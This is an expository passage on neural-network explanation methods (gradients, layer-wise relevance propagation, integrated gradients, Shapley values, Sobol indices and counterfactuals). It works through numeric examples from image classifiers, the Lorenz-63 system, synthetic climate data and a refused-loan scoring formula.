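Two examples illustrate the objection. In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, the journal version of the 2015 paper, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) describe a photograph of a scooter in which the gradient is large on the empty street. They consider this a valid explanation of the score's slope because adding motorbike-like shapes to the street would raise the score. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) describe a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The gradient is large on the flowers because changing those pixels could reveal more of the bird, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

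Both examples overstate what the gradient shows. Painting a motorbike onto a street is a large change, and the gradient describes only small ones. Large slopes on the street mean that slight changes of shade there would change the score, but these changes need not look like part of a motorbike. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the heatmap doesn't show whether a pixel should become lighter or darker to raise the score. A gradient heatmap therefore only partly answers the question "What would make this more of a car?"

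### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each added to its input.

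Let aᵢ be the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i then adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where R stands for relevance and the sum over k includes every neuron that feeds j.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ + h₂.

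At the input (1, 2), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 1 and the score f is 11. The backward pass has two steps:

1. The hidden neurons add 2 × 5 = 10 and 1 to the score, so h₁ receives a relevance of 10 and h₂ a relevance of 1.
2. The inputs add 1 and 4 to h₁, so its relevance of 10 splits into 2 for x₁ and 8 for x₂. They add 3 and −2 to h₂, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

The totals are 5 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Relevance adds up to 11 at the output, in the hidden layer and at the inputs. This is the conservation property, which Montavon and colleagues compare to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. It resembles completeness but uses no baseline, so the scores add up to the whole output.

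The slopes at this input are 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so the two explanations rank x₁ and x₂ differently. Relevance can also be negative, as in the −2 that x₂ receives through h₂. In a text example from Samek, Wiegand and Müller, a classifier correctly assigns a document to a medical topic, but words such as "astronaut" and "Shuttle" receive negative relevance because they count as evidence for a different topic, space. A heatmap of absolute slopes can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

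### How it relates to gradient × input

Multiplying the slopes of 5 and 3 by the inputs of 1 and 2 also gives 5 and 6. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule always gives the same scores as this method, gradient × input.

To see why, suppose that the relevance of every neuron j in some layer equals aⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is the slope of the score with respect to aⱼ. This holds in the last hidden layer, where the score is a weighted sum. An active neuron's output aⱼ equals the sum of its inputs, Σₖ zₖⱼ, so the two cancel in the rule and leave zᵢⱼcⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. Adding over the active neurons gives

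Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ,

and by the chain rule the sum is the slope of the score with respect to aᵢ. The same form therefore holds one layer further back, and eventually at the pixels. Ancona and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a stabilised form of the rule amounts to ordinary backpropagation with a modified slope at each nonlinear unit.

When a neuron has a bias, the equality depends on whether the denominator includes it. At x = 2, ReLU(x − 1) equals 1, because x adds 2 to the neuron's input and the bias subtracts 1. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the rule above, x receives 2/2 × 1 = 1 and relevance is conserved. If the denominator includes the bias, x receives 2/1 × 1 = 2, which matches gradient × input but exceeds the score. With the bias included, the basic rule also gives x zero relevance in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

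The basic rule is also unstable when the inputs to a neuron nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for one input and −99 for the other. A common remedy adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the inputs receive 50 and −49.5, which are smaller scores but add up to 0.5 instead of 1. A second remedy divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative inputs. Samek, Binder and colleagues use a version in which a neuron with relevance R passes 2R to its positive inputs and −R to its negative ones, which preserves the total when both kinds are present.

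Under the basic rule, relevance can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. In the example network, h₂ passes a relevance of 3 to x₁ at the input (1, 2.99), where h₂ is barely active, and none at (1, 3.01), where it is off. The stabilised rule removes this jump. Samek, Binder and colleagues state in the journal version that relevance changes gradually as the image changes, whereas gradient heatmaps can change abruptly, but this claim doesn't hold for the basic rule.

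### The region-perturbation experiment

Samek, Binder and colleagues compared heatmaps by removing the regions each heatmap ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls. They used two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise 205 types of scene from about 2.4 million MIT Places images and the other trained to recognise objects from 1.2 million ImageNet images. They tested the scene network on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene collection, and the object network on 5,040 from the ILSVRC2012 competition.

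For each image, they ranked non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the pixels in the top region with random values. They then replaced the second region as well, and continued for 100 steps, by which point 15.7 per cent of the image was gone. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The final measure, the "area over the perturbation curve", is

AOPC = average over images of [ 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ],

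where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. A heatmap does well if the score falls early.

Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards through the network, came second and clearly beat a random order of regions. The gradient was better than random on MIT Places, at least initially, but worse than random on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the scene network's local slopes were unreliable on SUN397 because it had not trained on those images.

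They published these results as curves relative to the random order, without listing the values. As a rough measure of visual noise, they list the heatmaps' average JPEG file sizes, which were 13 to 14 kilobytes for relevance and 22 to 25 for the gradient. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) reports a similar experiment that erased pixels from images of plants, with AOPC values of 0.372 for the gradient and 0.558 and 0.550 for two versions of relevance propagation. Samek, Wiegand and Müller also found that the score fell faster under relevance propagation than under the gradient in GoogleNet, a different image network.

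Details of the original experiment weaken the case for the basic rule. In the journal version, Samek, Binder and colleagues report that ε = 100 performed much better than ε = 0.01, and that ε = 1 did best in further tests with other region sizes. The setting closest to the basic rule was therefore not the best, and the better settings give up exact conservation. Region size also affected the ranking of the other methods, with deconvolution beating the gradient only for regions of 9 by 9 pixels or larger.

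### What removal measures

Removing a region is a large change, and a test that measures the effect of large changes favours explanations of level. The house model from the first section shows this clearly because its slopes and contributions are both exact. Suppose that removing a feature means resetting it to its value in the typical house.

| Order of removal | Predicted price at each step | AOPC |
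|---|---|---|
| By contribution: area, then bathrooms | 390, 300, 280 | 66.7 |
| By slope: bathrooms, then area | 390, 370, 280 | 43.3 |

The slopes are correct, but they do worse in this comparison because it tests how well they predict the effect of removal, which they were never meant to do.

Samek, Binder and colleagues argue that the test gives relevance propagation no artificial advantage, because the test doesn't depend on the conservation property. They add that the method may even be at a slight disadvantage, since it treats a score of zero as neutral, while a network trained to choose among many classes may be most uncertain at some positive score. These replies answer the charge that the test was built around one method, but the test still doesn't compare level and slope fairly. Samek and colleagues write that gradients address "a slightly different problem", because lowering the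 score along the gradient requires a change in a very particular direction, while their test targets regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction.

The result can reverse when heatmaps are tested with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to make a network misclassify an image. *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports such a test. On a network called VGG, gradient heatmaps had a median score of 81 and relevance propagation heatmaps 41, where higher is better. Attackers commonly compute these perturbations from gradients, so the test probably favours slopes, much as removal tests favour contributions.

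Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show formally in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of their tests, comprehensiveness, removes the features that an explanation selects and measures how far the model's output falls. Another, infidelity, multiplies the explanation's score for each feature by a change in that feature, then compares the sum with the actual change in output. These two tests disagree on the house model. If each explanation selects one feature, the contributions select floor area, whose removal lowers the price by 90, and the slopes select bathrooms, whose removal lowers it by 20, so comprehensiveness ranks the contributions higher. But when floor area changes by one square metre, the slope of 3 correctly predicts a price change of 3, while the contribution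 of 90, used in the same way, predicts 90, so infidelity ranks the slopes higher.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a test must justify the claim about the model that the test checks. By that standard, the region-perturbation experiment is good evidence that relevance propagation finds regions whose removal matters to the prediction. In the workshop paper *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) reach a compatible conclusion about gradients. They accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients did not necessarily find the features important to a prediction.

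Removal is a fairer test when both methods aim to explain level. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) compares such methods on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, applied to recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The experiment removed recording channels in ten steps on 596 test samples. Relevance propagation had the highest average AOPC by a large margin, ahead of gradient × input, and a random order scored 0.052. The two methods can differ on transformers because these networks multiply internal signals together, so the equality derived above for simple ReLU networks doesn't apply.

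### Adding the same function to every logit

Simonyan and colleagues explained logits instead of probabilities. They made this choice when generating images that a network would assign to a given class, since the probability of that class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. But the class probabilities do not determine the logits, so a logit may not isolate the class as it seems to.

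A classifier converts its logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so all class probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, it can make a logit's gradient look like anything without changing any prediction.

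Contributions to a logit have the same problem. Suppose that a classifier with two features has a car logit of 3x₁ and a truck logit of x₁ + x₂. At the input (2, 1) the logits are 6 and 3, and the probability of "car" is about 0.95. Adding 10x₂ to both logits raises them to 16 and 13 and leaves the probability at 0.95. With a baseline of (0, 0), the explanations are as follows:

| Output explained | Slopes for x₁, x₂ | Contributions of x₁, x₂ |
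|---|---|---|
| Car logit, original | 3, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Car logit, after adding 10x₂ | 3, 10 | 6, 10 |
| Car logit minus truck logit, in either version | 2, −1 | 4, −1 |

The second feature has no effect on the original car logit but becomes its largest contributor after the addition. In general, the integrated gradients of each logit change by the integrated gradients of g. Relevance propagation has the same problem, because its scores must add up to the logit, which has changed. In the extreme case, subtracting the car logit from both logits makes the car logit zero for every image. It then has no slopes or contributions, although the classifier recognises cars exactly as before.

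Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient heatmaps of ordinary networks look sensible because training leads the logits to carry information about which images are typical of each class. If all classes are equally common, a class's logit can be read, up to a constant, as the log probability of the image among images of that class. The gradient of the car logit then describes what would make the image a more typical picture of a car. A more realistic road, for example, might make the image more typical of both cars and trucks, without making "car" more likely than "truck". In experiments on small photographs, they found that training the logits to match such probabilities more closely improved gradient explanations, and that weakening the match made them worse. In one comparison, the training that improved explanations also lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent.

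Explaining the difference between two logits removes the ambiguity, because g cancels:

(fᵢ + g) − (fⱼ + g) = fᵢ − fⱼ = log(pᵢ/pⱼ).

The last row of the table is therefore the same in both versions. It also shows that x₂ is evidence against "car" when the alternative is "truck", which neither version of the car logit shows. Choosing the alternative class is part of the question, like choosing a baseline. If no single alternative stands out, one can explain log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), which compares one class with all the others together and is also unaffected by g. A difference is useful only if the method responds to the choice of class, but *EVO-LRP* (2025) warns that standard relevance propagation may produce much the same heatmap for every class.

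The removal test has the same ambiguity. With 10x₂ added, setting x₂ to 0 raises the probability of "car" from 0.95 to 0.98 but lowers the car logit from 16 to 6, so the logit alone would make x₂ look like crucial evidence for "car". Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend scoring such tests by the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit. But probabilities saturate. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is barely visible on a plot, although with two classes the difference between the logits has shrunk from 6.9 to 4.6. Scoring the test by that difference would avoid both problems.

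## Weather and climate models: tests where the right answer is known

Removal experiments on photographs rank explanations against one another, but the correct explanation is unknown. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) points out that even the best-ranked explanation may miss the features that matter most. In simulated systems, researchers write the function that generates the data, so they can compare each method with the true value of the quantity it is meant to measure. The function's derivatives give the true slopes. If the function is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the change in each term from its baseline value gives that feature's true contribution.

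However, the known answer describes the simulated system, while an explanation describes the network trained on it, so the two match only if the network has learned the function accurately, including its slopes.

### The Lorenz-63 system

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published a three-variable model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

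Here x is the strength of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. In a three-dimensional plot, the state circles one of two lobes shaped like butterfly wings and switches between them at irregular times. Near the centre, a tiny difference in the state can determine which lobe it circles next.

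Differentiating the right-hand sides gives the slope of each rate of change:

| Rate | Slope for x | Slope for y | Slope for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| dz/dt | y | x | −8/3 |

These slopes apply at a single instant. To get the slopes of a forecast, we follow a small change in the starting state along the whole trajectory. Let J be the matrix in the table and M the matrix of forecast slopes. M starts as the identity matrix and changes according to dM/dt = JM, with J evaluated at the current state. Meteorologists call this calculation the tangent-linear model.

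For example, suppose that the system starts at (0, 0, 20) and we forecast its state 0.25 time units later. Both x and y stay at zero, while z decays to 20e^(−2/3), or about 10.3. Solving the equation for M numerically gives these slopes:

| Forecast variable | Slope for initial x | Slope for initial y | Slope for initial z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| y | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

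The forecast is most sensitive to y, then to x, and least to z, but with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), a state of rest, z contributes the entire 10.3 and x and y contribute nothing. Using the long-run average state as the baseline would still attribute nothing to x and y, because the equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, so both variables average zero.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers to make this kind of forecast. They simulated 200,000 steps and used 64 per cent of them for training. On held-out data, the network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance. They applied seven explanation methods to it: the gradient, gradient × input, three rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

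They also computed three references from the equations, without using the network. The first is the matrix of true slopes. The second multiplies each true slope by the input's value, as gradient × input does. The third adds up true slopes along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients do.

The seven methods fell into three groups, each with its matching reference. The gradient grouped with the true slopes, relevance propagation with gradient × input, and Shapley values with integrated gradients. Signed scores from the gradient were almost uncorrelated with those from gradient × input and relevance propagation (−0.08 to 0.02). The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was a relevance rule that passes scores back only through positive inputs.

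Higgs and colleagues also plotted the scores across the butterfly. The gradient was largest near the centre, where y mattered most and z least, as in the example. Gradient × input gave x and y little credit there, and integrated gradients with the average state as baseline gave little credit to any of the three variables.

These results are strong evidence that the methods measure different quantities, but weaker evidence that any of them measures contribution correctly, because two of the references use the methods' own formulas. A high score for integrated gradients shows that the network's slopes along the path resemble the true ones, but not that a straight path from the average state is the right way to divide a forecast among interacting variables. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as the truth only for its own family of methods.

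The explanations agreed least with the references on the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if many of its slopes are wrong. Near the centre, the forecasts were worse but the network's slopes followed the true ones more closely, so accurate output is weak evidence of accurate slopes.

Higgs and colleagues advise analysts to settle on a question before choosing a method:

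- The gradient suits an analyst who wants to know where a small error in the starting state would change the forecast most.
- Integrated gradients and Shapley values suit an analyst who wants to know why a forecast differs from a chosen reference forecast.
- Gradient × input also explains a difference, but its baseline is fixed at zero. If the data have been standardised, zero is the average state.
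- Relevance propagation is better suited to checking which variables a network relies on than to finding where the system is unstable. Its baseline depends on the propagation rule, and rules that discard negative evidence are a poor choice when signs matter.

They also recommend reporting the baseline with every set of contributions. When they changed the baseline from the average state to a sample of states close to the one under study, the map of Shapley values looked much like the gradient map. This makes sense because, over a short distance, a contribution is approximately the slope times the distance.

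Their review includes a climate example from 2023, in which a network estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the contributions explain why the estimate is 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and are spread broadly across the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlight land and mid-latitude oceans.

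### Adjoint sensitivity in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters were computing slopes long before they used neural networks. They often want to know how one quantity, such as the wind energy in a region, depends on millions of starting values. Changing each value separately would require millions of forecasts. An adjoint model gets all the slopes from one backward calculation. If M₁, …, M₂₅ are the slope matrices for 25 successive time steps and g is the gradient of the chosen quantity with respect to the final state, then

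gradient at the start = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M₂₅ᵀ g.

The calculation starts on the right, with the final state, and works backward. Backpropagation does the same with the layers of a neural network, so a network's gradient is its adjoint sensitivity. Forecasters use these slopes to trace forecast errors back to the starting conditions and to decide where extra observations would help most. Slopes are the right quantity for both purposes because the errors are small.

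The adjoint of a physical weather model can therefore serve as an independent check on a neural one. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the intensification of the cyclone Xynthia depended on the same narrow band of moisture in a physical model and a neural one. Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a physical model with GraphCast, a neural weather model, and found that GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics.

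The gradients in the second comparison were numerically exact, so the error came from the neural model's slopes, not the explanation method. But physical weather models are also approximations, so a mismatch with one is less conclusive than a mismatch with Lorenz's equations.

### A synthetic climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes had earlier built a benchmark with known contributions. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. Every value is a departure from the usual temperature for that place and season, and the correlations between grid points come from real observations. The quantity to predict, a stand-in for some regional climate variable, is a sum of one term per grid point:

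F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each term is a line with five bends and random slopes, and nearby grid points have similar terms. Every term is zero when its temperature is at the usual value, which avoids the ambiguity in the earlier sine and cosine example. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of grid point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and tested it on the other 100,000, where it explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variance. Linear regression explained 65 per cent. For each test map, they calculated the correlation between a method's 458 scores and the true contributions.

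| Method | Average correlation with true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient | almost 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | almost 0 |
| Gradient × input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
| Basic relevance propagation | about 0.8 |
| Setting one grid point to zero | about 0.8 |

The relevance rule that keeps only positive inputs did worse. It gave every grid point on a map the same sign, so the Atlantic appeared to raise a prediction that it actually lowered.

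The gradient could score almost zero even if it was accurate. If every term is a straight line, βᵢxᵢ, reversing the sign of every temperature on the map reverses the sign of every contribution but leaves the slopes unchanged, so the correlation between slopes and contributions also changes sign. The benchmark generates a map and its reverse equally often, so even the true slopes would have an average correlation of zero with the true contributions. If the terms are curved, the correlations cancel only approximately.

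Integrated gradients scored 0.8, but it would score 1 on the true function F, because for a sum of separate terms it gives exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). Apart from small errors in approximating the integral, the shortfall must come from the network, which Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge only approximates F. Correlated inputs probably add to the shortfall. Neighbouring temperatures carry much the same information, so a network can rely too much on one grid point and too little on the next with hardly any effect on its predictions.

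The rankings also depend on the type of network. In a later study, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images, to decide whether square or circular frames covered more pixels in an image. They defined a pixel's true contribution as 1 in a square frame, −1 in a circular frame and 0 elsewhere. In the examples they examined, gradient × input and integrated gradients had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 with these values, partly because gradients become noisy in deeper networks. A combination of two relevance rules reached 0.8 to 0.9.

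That answer key is less certain than the climate one. Whether a pixel counts as 1 or −1 depends on the shape around it, so the function isn't a sum of separate pixel terms, and there are other defensible ways to divide the credit among pixels.

### Different questions or different quality?

Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement between methods comes from differences in what they measure and in their baselines. Their formula from the first section, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, shows how this happens. Suppose a model has learned the formula exactly and one case has the values (0.5, 1.8, 0.8, 0). The feature means are 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4.

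| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Contribution, baseline of zero | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Contribution, baseline of feature means | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.39 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value, averaged over the data | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.36 | −0.4 |

The top-ranked feature is X₃ by slope, X₂ with a baseline of zero, and X₁ in the last two rows. The contribution of X₃ changes sign because the square of X₃ (0.64) is between the square of its mean (0.25) and the mean of its square (1). All the scores are correct for this model.

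For any feature, the three contribution rows differ only by an amount that is the same in every case. The three sets of contributions for X₃ are therefore perfectly correlated across cases, although they rank X₃ differently within a single case.

Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data, which contain records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended within two years. The methods' rankings of the features for each person differed substantially, but for any one feature, the scores from all methods except plain gradients correlated highly across people. Nobody knows the true contributions in these data, so the agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

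The accuracy tests used simulations with 12 features and 200 trained networks for each setting. With standardised inputs, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and approximate Shapley values all correlated highly with the true effects, but gradients did not. For a linear effect the true slope is constant, so any variation in the network's slope from case to case is an error and carries no information about the contribution.

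But the simulations also showed differences in quality that the choice of baseline can't explain. Gradient × input and integrated gradients can share a baseline of zero, yet gradient × input did much worse on nonlinear effects. For X₃², gradient × input gives 2X₃², twice the true contribution, and for more complicated curves the error varies. A relevance rule that weights positive and negative inputs differently did little better than guessing on some nonlinear effects.

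The features in the simulations were also independent and didn't interact, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge, which leaves out two likely sources of disagreement. Interactions can make methods with the same baseline disagree, as with min(x₁, x₂) earlier, and correlations make the treatment of missing features matter. Real data such as COMPAS can have both interactions and correlations, so the simulations don't show how much of the disagreement on such data comes from baselines alone.

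In a last experiment, Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome, and checked whether each method gave its ten largest scores to the ten that mattered. Gradients did this almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features. Methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse, partly because a relevant feature near its baseline value scores close to zero, as floor area did in the first section.

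### Slopes averaged over many inputs

Engineers face a similar sorting problem when a simulation has hundreds of inputs and they want to know which ones they can safely fix at a standard value. This field is called global sensitivity analysis. Its usual measure is the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, either alone or through interactions. For independent inputs,

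Tᵢ = (average variance of f when only xᵢ varies) / (total variance of f),

where the average runs over the values of the other inputs. Estimating this index can take a great many runs of the simulation. A cheaper measure is the mean squared slope,

νᵢ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² over all inputs.

Ilya Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko connected the two in 2009. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, state the result for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

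Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² × total variance of f).

If an input's mean squared slope is small enough relative to the total variance, its share of the variance must be small too.

We can verify the constant by fixing every input except one. The output is then a function g(x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which we can write as a sum of cosines:

g(x) = a₀ + a₁cos(πx) + a₂cos(2πx) + …

The variance of g is ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …). Differentiating multiplies the k-th term by kπ and turns its cosine into a sine, so the mean squared slope is ½π²(a₁² + 4a₂² + 9a₃² + …), which is at least π² times the variance. Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by the total variance gives the inequality. For g(x) = cos(πx), the variance is ½ and the mean squared slope is π²/2. The two sides are then equal, so no smaller constant would work.

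The bound is usually not exact. For f(x) = x, the variance is 1/12 and the mean squared slope is 1, so the bound is 12/π², or about 1.22, although the true share is 1. Kucherenko and Song derive the same ratio of bound to true share for any function that is linear in the input being studied. For normally distributed inputs, the input's variance replaces the factor 1/π², and the bound can be exact for a linear function. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives an example with two such inputs in which the bound and the true share are both ½.

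*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extends the inequality to a wider class of distributions. But *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that some heavy-tailed distributions have no constant for which the inequality holds, and proposes weighted versions of it.

Estimating slopes by changing one input at a time takes d + 1 runs for each sampled point, where d is the number of inputs. According to Kucherenko and Song, a backward calculation gives all the slopes with at most about six times the computation of one run. For the synthetic climate's 458 inputs, that is the equivalent of at most about 6 runs per point instead of 459. But the inequality would not apply directly to that climate, because its temperatures are correlated.

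A large mean squared slope does not imply a large share of the variance. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200πx₂),

with both inputs independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope for x₁ is always 1. The slope for x₂ is 2π cos(200πx₂), because the factor of 200π from differentiating far outweighs the 0.01.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 2π² ≈ 19.7 |
| Variance contributed | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 | 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 |
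| Share of variance | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| Upper bound on the share | 122% | about 2,400% |

The mean squared slope for x₂ is almost 20 times the next largest, yet x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.02. The inequality still holds, but it gives a bound of 2,400 per cent, which is useless.

The slope for x₂ is steep but changes sign 200 times between 0 and 1, so each small rise soon cancels the previous fall. Integrated gradients reflect this cancellation because they keep the slope's sign, which squaring removes. Kucherenko and Song also show that if the slope's size is always at least some positive number c, the input's share of the variance is at least c²/(12 × total variance). Such a slope never reaches zero, so it can't change sign, and the output either rises or falls across the input's whole range.

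## A refused loan: what the refusal rests on and what would reverse it

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why, and also what would change the decision. Suppose that a lender uses the formula

score = 600 − 20 × min(missed payments, 5) + 2 × income in thousands of euros

and approves applicants who score at least 590. The formula ignores missed payments beyond the fifth. An applicant with 8 missed payments and an income of 40 scores 600 − 100 + 80 = 580, so the lender refuses. The baseline is an applicant with no missed payments and an income of 50, who scores 700.

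The difference to explain is −120. Missed payments contribute −100 and income contributes −20 under both integrated gradients and Shapley values, because each feature has its own term in the formula. The refusal therefore rests mainly on missed payments. But removing one missed payment from the record doesn't change the score, because the formula treats six or seven missed payments the same as five. An extra 5 thousand of income raises the score to 590 and reverses the decision.

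Removing four of the eight missed payments still raises the score to 600. The slope of zero is correct for removing one payment, but it wrongly suggests that removing four would have no effect either.

| Question | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| What does the refusal rest on? | −100 | −20 |
| What would a small change do? | One fewer: no effect | One thousand more: +2 |
| What is the smallest change in this feature alone that reverses the refusal? | Four fewer | 5 thousand more |

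We can also use the slope for income to answer the last question, because the score is linear in income. The applicant is 10 points short and the slope is 2, so the answer is 10/2 = 5. The same calculation fails for missed payments because it would require dividing by a slope of zero.

### Counterfactual explanations

An answer to the last question is a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using these explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and change future ones. The counterfactual is usually the input x′ closest to the applicant's input x among those that would get a favourable decision. For the loan, this means minimising the distance between x′ and x subject to f(x′) ≥ 590.

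Which counterfactual is closest depends on how we measure distance. If one missed payment counts as much as one thousand euros, removing four missed payments is a distance of 4 and raising income by five thousand euros is a distance of 5, so the closest counterfactual changes the payment record. If we instead record income in tens of thousands, the income change is a distance of only 0.5 and becomes the closest. Rankings of slopes depend on units in the same way.

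Even a small change may be impossible to make. Researchers use the word recourse for a change that a person can actually make to reverse a decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) quotes an early caveat that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, because some features cannot change and some changes are unlikely. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, although the lender might correct an error or disregard old entries. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) argues that loan applicants generally can't change their credit history or job status, and that lenders don't know what such changes would cost them. It adds that the law requires explanations but not recourse. A lender could therefore cite missed payments and never mention that 5 thousand more in income would have been enough.

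People also limit which changes they will accept. In a user study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out income increases above 20 per cent because they would require a new job. Our applicant needs 12.5 per cent more. If the lender raised the threshold to 600, the applicant would need 25 per cent more, which this participant would reject.

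### What contributions leave open

An applicant who sees only the contributions might try to work out from them what a change would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this can be impossible. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that, if a model is a sum of one term per feature, each feature gets the score that its own term would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
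- **The set of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in a given way near the input and bend as needed farther away. ReLU networks can do this.
- **The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.** Otherwise there is no room for the bends.

To see how the proof works for the loan, suppose the applicant doesn't know how the lender penalises missed payments, and consider three possible rules. Each deducts nothing for a clean record and 100 points for eight missed payments.

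| Deduction for missed payments | Contribution | Score with one payment removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for each of the first five, then nothing more | −100 | 580, refused |
| 12.5 for each | −100 | 592.5, approved |
| 20 for each of the first six, then 10 back for each further one | −100 | 570, refused |

Every complete and linear method gives missed payments −100 and income −20 under all three rules. Removing one missed payment leaves the score unchanged under the first rule, raises it under the second and lowers it under the third. The applicant can't work out which of these will happen from the contributions or from the scores of 580 and 700, because they are the same under all three rules.

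The general proof follows the same steps. It takes any two ways the output could respond to a feature near the input and extends each beyond that neighbourhood, so that both models have the same total difference in output between input and baseline. Completeness and linearity then require the two models to have identical contributions, so any method of reading the contributions must give the same answer for both.

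In this sense, contributions can be no better than guessing. Suppose a reader who sees contributions of −100 and −20 concludes, with probability p, that removing one payment raises the score. The reader is right with probability p under the second rule and 1 − p under the third. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a biased coin. With a reliable reading, both would be close to 1.

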